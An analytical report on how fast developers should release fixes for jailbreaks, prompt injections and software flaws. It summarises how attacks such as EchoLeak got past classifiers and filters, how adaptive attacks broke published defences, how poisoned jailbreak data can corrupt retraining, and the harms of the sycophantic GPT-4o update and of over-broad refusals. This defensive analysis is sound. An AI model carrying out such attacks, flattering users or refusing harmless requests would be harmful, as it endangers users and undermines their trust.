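Most of the classifier's success depended on proliferation. Averaged over familiar and altered attacks, the attack success rate was 12% without any variants and about 1.3% with the full set. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, though using the strongest model instead of the weakest still lowered the attack success rate by about 40%.

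All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system did. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, and the retrained classifier's was minimal. But the test was rather easy. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the classifier had trained on requests from the same collection. Software had also filtered out requests with inappropriate content. The collection probably contained few of the harmless requests that an overly sensitive classifier refuses, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a chemistry student's about explosives.

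Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the event, and didn't measure how long that would take. Retraining a small classifier on about 12,000 examples, as they did, probably takes hours, but noticing the attack and checking the new classifier could easily take days. If a single answer can cause enormous harm, blocking the second attempt is too late. Peng and colleagues accept this and expect the method to work best when attackers need many exchanges with the model to do serious damage.

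Later research supports regular retraining. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that detectors trained once perform poorly against newer jailbreaks, but that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a continuously retrained detector to keep up. It also tested a monitor that identifies a jailbreak by checking whether the same wording gets a model to answer other requests already known to be harmful. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than ordinary detectors did, but it caught some new ones that the retrained detector had missed, so it could help reveal attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed.

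*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the method as part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections, its stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The paper's experiments also showed that an attacker who gets doctored jailbreaks into the training data can make the new classifier block chosen kinds of harmless request or let harmful ones through. The experiments used one of Meta's open classifiers, so Anthropic's system may resist the attack better. Still, the risk is a good reason for developers not to train on every reported jailbreak and release the result automatically, even though that would be fastest.

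### Retraining the model

Retraining the model changes its behavior everywhere, including in conversations where no filter would detect a problem. It can also make the model resist an attack while still doing the user's task, whereas a filter usually has to block the whole request. Retraining takes time because the developer has to collect attacks, train on them and then repeat its broad tests.

OpenAI retrained the Atlas browser agent between releases, so retraining doesn't always have to wait for the next model. Doing so is probably more practical for a model used in only one product, since the developer has fewer uses to test. For a general model that thousands of companies have built on, retraining will usually follow the release schedule.

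### Documented times from report to fix

Code changes can be very quick or very slow. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new flaws. They could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

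CAISI at first thought the two software flaws were useless to attackers because other security measures blocked them. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. If OpenAI had learned of the flaws without this demonstration, it might well have left the fixes for a routine release.

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began working with OpenAI to look for universal jailbreaks that would get its systems to help with biological weapons. AISI tested prototypes first and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. AISI also found settings that let harmful content into or out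 of the product without a moderation check, and OpenAI corrected them.

OpenAI doesn't say how long each of these fixes took. It gave AISI unusual help, including access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This cooperation should make both finding and fixing flaws faster than usual.

Microsoft took much longer to fix EchoLeak, the email flaw in its Copilot assistant (CVE-2025-32711). When an employee asked Copilot a question, the assistant could read an attacker's email and leak internal data through its answer, without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a prompt injection classifier, a filter on links and a restriction on which websites Copilot's answers could load content from.

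| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Security, a start-up, finds the flaw and reports it privately |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft discovers related problems, then deploys a full fix on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Security make the flaw public |

The fix therefore took about four months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, counts five, which is roughly the time until publication. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw. He thought one reason was the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. The failed first attempt must also have added to the delay.

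Once the fix was ready, customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. But this was partly luck, since for four months any attacker who found it could have used it against any company with Copilot. The response was slow despite high severity scores. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

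Microsoft had already dealt with a similar flaw. In February 2024, a researcher reported that a malicious email could make Copilot collect data from a user's inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. *Trust No AI* recounts that Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Security had a version that worked without a click. The first fix may have worked as Microsoft intended, but a stranger could still give Copilot instructions by email, and Copilot's answers could still carry data out.

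After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral describe this as restoring a security boundary. Copilot may miss useful information in those messages, but such a restriction is more likely than another link filter to stop the next version of the attack.

Fixes for smaller products vary even more. In August 2025 the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger published about one report a day on prompt injection and related flaws in AI tools. By mid-month the series had covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules and several others, as Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). According to *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, and many of the makers fixed theirs quickly after he reported them.

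Other makers didn't respond. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) explains that Rehberger's series also publicised such cases to press the companies to act. This can work, but until there is a fix, attackers can read about the flaw, and users can only restrict the tool's permissions themselves or stop using it.

Many coding agents run on the user's own computer, so even a prompt fix may have to wait for installation. If the tool depends on a hosted model, though, its maker can refuse connections from outdated versions. That would close the patch gap almost immediately, but it would interrupt people's work.

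### Do fixes only stop the attacks they were built for?

Copilot's history supports the common objection that each rapid fix blocks a particular attack but leaves its variants working. The best evidence for this objection is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates close to zero.

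Those original tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that adapted their attacks by writing a batch of attempts, scoring how close each came to working, and using the best to write the next. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time.

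| Kind of defence | What it did | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Marked trusted text, or repeated the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% |
| Model training | Trained the model on known prompt injections | 96% for one defence designed for agents |
| Model training | Trained the model to resist known jailbreaks | 100% |
| Filters | Used a separate classifier to detect attacks | Above 90% for three filters and 71% for a fourth |
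| Hidden checks | Ran the task again with a different request and compared the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The tests differed between defences, so the table doesn't show which kind is best. Comparing old and adapted attacks on the same defence is more useful. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences based on instructions and 2% against the agent trained on prompt injections. A developer who tested such a fix only on reported attacks would conclude that it had worked.

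On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

These results also cast some doubt on *Rapid Response*. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in that experiment in advance, and none were adapted to the retrained classifier. The 93.6% reduction may therefore greatly overstate the protection against an attacker who keeps trying. However, Nasr and colleagues attacked fixed defences, whereas rapid response relies on the developer continually updating them. Neither experiment tested a persistent attacker against a defender who also keeps adapting.

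Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when the attacks adapted during training. OpenAI's GPT-Red works in roughly this way, so there is reason to expect more from it than from training on last month's reports. However, the model OpenAI trained with GPT-Red still failed often on unfamiliar tasks.

The main reply to the objection is that a fix can be valuable without stopping every variant, because it makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and say they were not studying how hard each defence was to break. Some of their attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score, which the developer of a hosted product can keep secret. They agree that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

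In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, compares how long the team took to break two models released six months apart. The team broke the older model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, at least 40 times as long. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate work on safeguards and only a little to models becoming more capable.

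The improvement is also uneven. For one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects, where the developer had invested less. The latest models from different companies took from half an hour to five hours to break, and the team still succeeded with every model it tried. Davies thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem, because attackers' methods keep improving as well.

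Seven hours of an expert's time isn't much for someone who wants to build a weapon, but the developer of a hosted model can watch for jailbreak attempts. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI could continue only because OpenAI had turned off account bans. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finding the jailbreak, though they could open another account.

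Making jailbreaks take longer to find also helps more if the developer responds quickly. Suppose attackers start looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the developer blocks the last one, and the developer takes 24 hours to notice and block each one. If finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes, the attackers have a working one more than 99% of the time. If it takes seven hours, they have one 77% of the time (24 hours out of every 31). But if the developer also cuts its response time to one hour, that falls to about 13%. Real attackers don't work around the clock, and the next jailbreak may be harder to find than the last, but the general point should hold.

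Fixing known attacks is useful too, because most people who misuse a model probably copy a jailbreak from someone else. Many systems are still vulnerable to these attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that tests AI systems, found in October that a set of jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, averaged over the systems it tested. Three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, perhaps because the unusual wording made the danger easier to recognise.

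### Models that nobody can recall

Those three models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, are open-weight, which means anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the model on their own hardware. Someone determined to misuse them doesn't need a jailbreak, so their good results against jailbreaks are weak evidence of how safe they are from such a person.

A safety classifier is a separate program, so anyone running the model at home can leave it out and write their own standing instructions. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing, which changes its weights. Davies reports much less progress on safeguards when attackers can do this.

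Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working on every machine that has a copy, without connecting to the developer's servers. Taking down the official download does little, since people can share their copies. Nobody can monitor these private uses or ban the users. So almost every fix in the opening table depends on the cooperation of whoever holds a copy, and withholding the model works only before its release.

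Whether people who run an open-weight model install a fix depends on the flaw. A company that uses the model for its email assistant would be the victim of a prompt injection, so it has good reason to install a better version or restrict the assistant's permissions. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the version that gives it. A developer has to find serious flaws that help such people before it publishes the weights, because it can't make them install a fix later.

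## When a hurried fix does harm

If a developer sends a fix to every user at once, any fault in it reaches all of them. The fault can break machines that nobody would ever have attacked, whereas the original flaw hurts people only if an attacker finds and uses it. This is the main argument for testing fixes before release, and there is good evidence for it.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined 4,080 fixes for 3,094 publicly known vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5% of the fixes harmed the software in some way, and 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. Attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws in VulnCheck's count. A randomly chosen fix therefore seems more likely to harm the software than its flaw is to be exploited.

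The comparison is rough, because the two rates come from different software and different decades, and a break-in usually does more harm than a broken feature. The comparison also reverses for flaws in the KEV catalogue, which attackers have already used. But most flaws aren't in the catalogue, and an administrator has a reasonable case for taking a week to test the fixes for those.

If a company installs 20 fixes and each has an independent 5% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real figure will vary, since the 2017 data cover only open-source software and the Linux kernel accounts for about 30% of the vulnerabilities. The rates also combine hurried and unhurried fixes, so they don't show how much of the damage came from haste.

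An incomplete fix can do harm without breaking anything. Users think they are safe and drop other precautions, while the published change shows attackers where to look. Careful review doesn't fully prevent incomplete fixes. The Linux kernel has a stricter process for security fixes than for ordinary bugs, yet *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection* (2025) found enough incomplete security fixes to build a dataset.

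Waiting for a big scheduled release is not necessarily safer. Li and Paxson found that security fixes tend to be smaller and more localised than other bug fixes. They also cite earlier research on two projects where larger updates were more likely to need correcting later. A small fix released by itself may therefore be less risky than the same fix inside a large release, and if something breaks, engineers know which change to undo.

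### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, so a fault there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company tested new program code extensively, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, called rapid response content, consisted of data files with rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike wanted these to keep up with attackers, so it sent them to all customers at once after an automatic check.

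In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule with 21 fields, but its Falcon program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This was harmless while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon didn't read the missing value. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read past the end of its list.

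CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) makes it possible to see how the fault got past each check.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | The test rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four earlier releases in March and April | These rules also had a wildcard there |
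| Automatic check before release | The checking program assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike didn't use one for this kind of update |

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not help the many machines already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. Microsoft estimated that the update had hit about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines, where the crashes caused serious disruption. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike could report that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online.

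CrowdStrike would probably have prevented all this if it had tested the new rules in a working copy of Falcon before releasing them, because the copy would have crashed. It relied instead on the March stress test, the automatic check and the success of the earlier rules.

CrowdStrike released the file "as part of regular operations" to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not in response to an emergency. The company had built a fast route for urgent updates and then used it for routine ones. It was more careful with the repairs. It wrote one on the day of the crash but didn't put it into production until eight days later.

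### Cloudflare, December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic to its customers' websites and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's filter inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of each request, but many vulnerable sites accepted requests of up to a megabyte, so Cloudflare decided to raise its limit to match.

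According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers began releasing the higher limit gradually. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing new filter rules couldn't handle the new limit. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they switched it off. They made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds.

The off switch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule. But because of an error that had been in the code for years, it then looked for the results the rule would have produced, and failed when it found none.

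| Time on 5 December (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Cloudflare switches off the testing tool |
| 08:48 | The change reaches the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts go off, and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic recovers |

Websites that used Cloudflare's older software with its standard set of rules returned error messages for 25 minutes. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. The outage was probably much better than a break-in for sites with the React flaw, but it brought no benefit to the other sites.

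Cloudflare had made a similar mistake on 18 November, when an automatic update to its bot-detection classifier took down much of its network for about two hours and ten minutes. The company had started to change how it released such updates but hadn't finished when the second outage happened.

Cloudflare's urgent change to protect its customers went out in stages and did no known damage. The outage came from a separate housekeeping change that could have gone through the same stages or waited until the next week. The outage therefore doesn't show that Cloudflare should have been slower to protect its customers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing more such outages, concedes that the company rarely needs to change its whole network within seconds.

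### The outages of November 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, released an emergency update for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70% of websites needed the update and that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The underlying bugs were decades old, but Wiz, one of the security companies that found them, said frontier AI models had made it much easier to turn them into a working exploit.

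Attacks were already under way, so there was very little reason to wait. Some government websites went offline that day. Cloudflare started blocking attacks on its customers' sites at 03:02 UTC, which gave customers some protection while they installed the update.

On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages failed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to patching after the PHP alert, saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same cause.

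The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agency staggered arrivals the next day because logging in put the most strain on the network. A source told Matishak that the agency's classified national security work continued unimpeded.

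This case is good evidence that patching can take down an important system, but much weaker evidence that haste caused the outage. The network went down 27 days after the emergency update, during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance". No public account explains which step failed or whether anyone skipped a test.

Several other large organisations had outages in the same week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists the causes those organisations gave.

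| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |

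Nobody has shown that any of these outages came from patching flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. It didn't say what its network fix was for, so there is no basis for calling it a security patch.

Former security officials nevertheless warn more generally that pressure to fix flaws quickly can make downtime more likely if the people doing the work aren't careful, according to *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP updates did cause some other limited outages and delays. They also quote Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, who thinks AI is still better at exploiting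 bugs than at fixing them. If he is right, organisations will have to install more patches without much help from AI in making them reliable.

One way to limit the risk is to declare fewer emergencies. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation disclosed a third, related flaw a few days after the October update. The foundation judged that an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release. Administrators were still dealing with the first update, so this spared them a second emergency within a week.

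### When the fix changes a model's behaviour

After a bad fix, a model usually keeps answering, but it refuses harmless requests or behaves differently in conversations unrelated to the flaw. Cloudflare's alarms went off within three minutes because error messages are easy to count, much easier than answers that are slightly worse than they were last week.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which had reached ChatGPT's users by 25 April 2025, is a good example, although it was an ordinary improvement and not a security fix. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

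*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

Part of the cause was probably a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened an older one that had limited flattery. The trial with users also relied on what people liked at the time, so it was unlikely to catch the problem.

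OpenAI took longer to decide that there was a problem than to carry out either of its fixes. It concluded that something was wrong by Sunday, about two days after the launch. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

When a developer hurries to block something dangerous, the more common harm is that harmless requests are refused too. Suppose a product gets ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a new safety classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop at most 100 dangerous ones. That may still be worthwhile if a single dangerous answer could help someone build a weapon.

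Anthropic knowingly accepted this kind of harm when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Such a person's questions are often hard to tell from a medical researcher's, so the company blocked almost all biology requests at launch, including legitimate ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

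Anthropic then spent several weeks developing a more precise classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It used the new rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. With the new version, announced on 7 August, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests.

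That figure suggests that, if the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 biology requests the old classifier diverted were ones Anthropic later let Fable 5 answer. They included requests from people asking what their lab results meant, students learning biology, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Claude Opus 5 answered these people instead, but they still lost out because they had come for the stronger model.

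Even after the August update, Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on it for research or drug development. Anthropic also didn't say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from accepting more risk.

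Blocking broadly first and refining later seems right when the harm could be catastrophic and the blocked users have a decent alternative. It is harder to justify for milder harms, especially if the developer has set no date for refining the block. An overly broad block doesn't cause embarrassing incidents, so it can easily stay in place long after the emergency.

### How a fix can be both fast and tested

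Much of the delay in releasing a fix comes from waiting for a meeting, for someone to write the tests, or for a person with the right permissions to wake up, rather than from the testing itself. A developer can take care of most of this before it knows what the next flaw will be.

Automatic regression tests are the obvious place to start because they take almost no staff time once someone has written them. CrowdStrike now has a test that puts a specific value in each field of every type of rule, which should catch any repeat of the July 2024 fault. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is a saved collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. The collection has to be large because, with only 100 requests, a rise in false refusals from 1% to 2% means one extra refusal, which could easily be chance. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes a couple of thousand requests.

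Regression tests miss any failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had many tests, but none measured sycophancy. Having people use the new version for an hour before release helps a little, but only if someone has the authority to stop the release when those testers say it feels wrong.

A staged rollout can catch some failures that tests miss. The developer releases the change to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing breaks. Cloudflare already did this for its program code. Each new version went to the company's own employees, then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the error rate or another health measure got worse, the system automatically restored the old version. After the two outages, Cloudflare decided to roll out changes to settings the same way.

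Releasing a fix in stages can greatly reduce the harm from a severe fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent its July update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have taken down about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The first stage could have been short, since the crashes began almost immediately.

Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. If a fix breaks one session in 1,000, a first stage of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one failure, but a single failure may look like ordinary noise. A small first stage can also leave out the users who would have trouble. Cloudflare's December fault affected only customers with a particular combination of old software and standard rules, so a first stage without any of them would have missed it. Some defects take months to appear. Microsoft began deploying its faulty network fix in the summer,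 and the outage came in November.

Releasing a fix in stages also leaves some users unprotected for longer. If the fix is public, attackers can study it while most users are still waiting for it. If the product is hosted, an attacker may be able to open several accounts and use one that doesn't have the fix yet. It therefore makes sense to move an urgent security fix through the stages in hours rather than weeks.

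An even safer first stage is to have the filter record what it would have blocked while letting everything through. Cloudflare's firewall has a setting like this, and the tool Cloudflare switched off in December was for testing new rules before customers got them. A developer could run a new safety classifier this way on live traffic for an hour, look through a sample of the requests it would have stopped, and find the worst false refusals before they affected any user. The classifier doesn't protect anyone during that hour, so this is a poor choice if people are already using the jailbreak to do serious harm.

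If a bad fix gets through anyway, the developer needs a quick way to undo it. A rollback works only if the old version is still available and the broken system can still receive instructions. CrowdStrike withdrew its file, which protected machines that hadn't loaded it yet, but many of those that had were already crashing on every restart. Cloudflare detected its fault in three minutes and needed another 21 to reverse it. Its own access controls had blocked staff from the tools they needed. During the November outage, some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was also down.

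A rehearsal can reveal these problems. A team that practises a rollback every few months will find out who lacks a password, which tool depends on the failed system, and whether the off switch works on every kind of rule. CrowdStrike added rollback tests to its plans after July 2024, and Cloudflare promised more frequent drills. Even a perfect rollback restores the flaw the fix was meant to remove, so the developer should have a cruder mitigation ready, such as switching off the affected feature, to use while it repairs the fix.

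An AI developer has to decide what happens when a safeguard breaks. Cloudflare is changing many of its systems to let traffic through when a component fails, and expects to let customers of some services choose whether to allow or block it. Letting traffic through makes sense for a bot detector, because a website that lets in a few bots is usually better than one that nobody can reach. For a classifier that guards against biological weapons, it is safer to block the request or send it to a weaker model.

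Finally, a developer can agree on an emergency approval process in advance, as Anthropic advises organisations that automate patching to do. The developer decides who may authorise an urgent release at any hour, which tests they may not skip, and when the change must go back through the normal process. Under Cloudflare's version, called "break glass", certain employees can get extra permissions for a short time to deal with a severe incident.

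Emergency approval saves time but doesn't catch faults, and people tend to use a fast route for changes that aren't urgent. CrowdStrike's routine data gathering and Cloudflare's maintenance both went out through a fast route. A rule requiring anyone who uses the emergency route to name the attack or serious harm that can't wait for the normal one would have stopped both.

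## Working out when to release a fix

Each day of testing makes a finished fix less likely to break something, but also gives attackers another day to use the flaw. A developer with rough estimates of both risks can calculate how long to wait. The calculation is simplest for a hosted product, where releasing a fix protects every user at once.

### The cost of waiting

If the developer releases the fix after t days of testing, the expected cost is

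D(1 − e⁻ʰᵗ) + pBe⁻ᵏᵗ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | Chance per day that someone attacks, if nobody has yet |
| D | Loss if they do |
| p | Chance that the fix breaks something if nobody tests it |
| B | Cost of that breakage |
| k | Rate at which testing removes the risk of breakage |

The first term is the expected loss from an attack during the wait. If h is 0.05, the product has about a 95% chance of going one day without an attack and about a 22% chance of going 30 days. The chance for t days is e⁻ʰᵗ, so the chance of an attack before the fix is 1 − e⁻ʰᵗ.

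The second term is the expected damage from the fix itself. It starts at pB and shrinks by the same proportion each day. If k is 0.5, a day of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk, and half the risk is gone after 1.4 days.

To find the best wait, the developer can compare the expected attack losses that waiting adds with the expected breakage that testing removes. At the start, these rates are hD and kpB a day. After t days, they have fallen to hDe⁻ʰᵗ and kpBe⁻ᵏᵗ. When k exceeds h, the second rate falls faster. So if hD is also larger than kpB on the first day, waiting always adds more expected loss than it removes, and the developer should release the fix immediately.

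If hD is smaller than kpB, waiting pays until the two rates are equal. Setting them equal and solving for t gives the best wait:

t = ln(kpB / hD) / (k − h)

(If k is smaller than h, attacks come faster than testing makes progress. Immediate release is then best as long as an attack would cost more than pB.)

### An invented example

Suppose an attack would cost $10 million and a broken fix would cost $2 million. The untested fix has a 10% chance of breaking something, and k is 0.5. At first, testing reduces the expected cost of breakage by $100,000 a day (0.5 × 0.10 × $2 million). Releasing the fix immediately is best if the chance of attack is above 1% a day, because 1% of $10 million is also $100,000.

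| Daily chance of attack | Release at once | Wait 1.4 days | Wait 4.6 days | Wait 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200,000 | $113,000 | $66,000 | $296,000 |
| 0.5% | $200,000 | $169,000 | $247,000 | $1.39 million |
| 5% | $200,000 | $775,000 | $2.07 million | $7.77 million |

At 0.1% a day, the best wait is about 4.6 days, which cuts the expected cost by two-thirds. At 5% a day, it is best to release the fix immediately, and waiting 4.6 days raises the expected cost about tenfold.

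Waiting 30 days is worse than releasing an untested fix in all three rows, even when attacks are unlikely. After ten days, testing has cut the expected cost of breakage to less than $1,400, so waiting another 20 days saves little more and leaves systems exposed for longer.

Now suppose the daily chance of attack is 5%, but the developer can immediately add a temporary block that cuts it to 0.5%. The best plan is then to add the block, test the fix for about 1.4 days and release it. The expected cost is $169,000, compared with $200,000 for releasing the untested fix and $775,000 for testing for 1.4 days without the block.

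The advantage over immediate release is only $31,000, though, and a clumsy block could easily cost more than that by refusing legitimate requests. A block is worth far more when the fix doesn't exist yet. If engineers need ten days to write the fix, the expected loss from attacks in that time is about $3.9 million without the block and $490,000 with it. If attackers get around the block while the fix is in testing, the chance of attack goes back to 5% and the developer should release the fix immediately.

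Companies that run other people's software sometimes do something similar. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations do or don't install fixes, notes that overworked security teams may choose "virtual patching" because it is less invasive. Virtual patching blocks attacks on a flaw without changing the vulnerable program.

### Evidence on how long to wait

The best-known studies of patch timing cover when customers should install a fix, rather than when developers should release one. The trade-off is much the same, except that a customer who waits can learn from the problems other customers have with the fix.

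Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised administrators to install a patch as soon as the expected cost of not installing it reached that of installing it. To measure how often patches fail, they examined 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. The makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. For half of those 20, a warning appeared within 17.5 days, but the slowest warning took 500 days.

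Problems with the patches came to light quickly at first and then more slowly, with bends in the curve at about 10 and 30 days after release. Beattie and colleagues therefore suggested that administrators who couldn't estimate the chance of a break-in install patches at one of those two points. The curve was based on only 20 bad patches, and they admit that a larger sample would give more confidence that the bends were real.

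They also make a small mistake in describing the best time to patch as the moment when the two expected costs are equal, because the total is usually lowest at some other time. In the invented example with a 5% daily chance of attack, the two costs are equal after about eight hours, when they add up to $337,000, while releasing at once costs $200,000.

Their data are still useful for comparing kinds of testing. If half of all bad patches come to light in 17.5 days, k is only about 0.04, so waiting for other people to complain reveals bad patches far more slowly than the active testing in the example. With that k, an 18% chance of a bad patch and the same invented losses, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of attack is below about 0.14% a day. At 0.1%, the best wait is about nine days. Slow testing makes waiting worthwhile much less often, but when it is worthwhile, the best wait is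 longer.

Waiting for others to try a fix also works only if somebody goes first. Beattie and colleagues note in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A developer using a staged rollout doesn't have this problem, because it decides who gets the fix first.

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) compared update policies against real attacks. Its database, compiled from more than 500 public reports, covers about 350 campaigns between 2008 and January 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are skilled hacking groups that pursue their targets over long periods. Only 162 of the campaigns exploited a software flaw.

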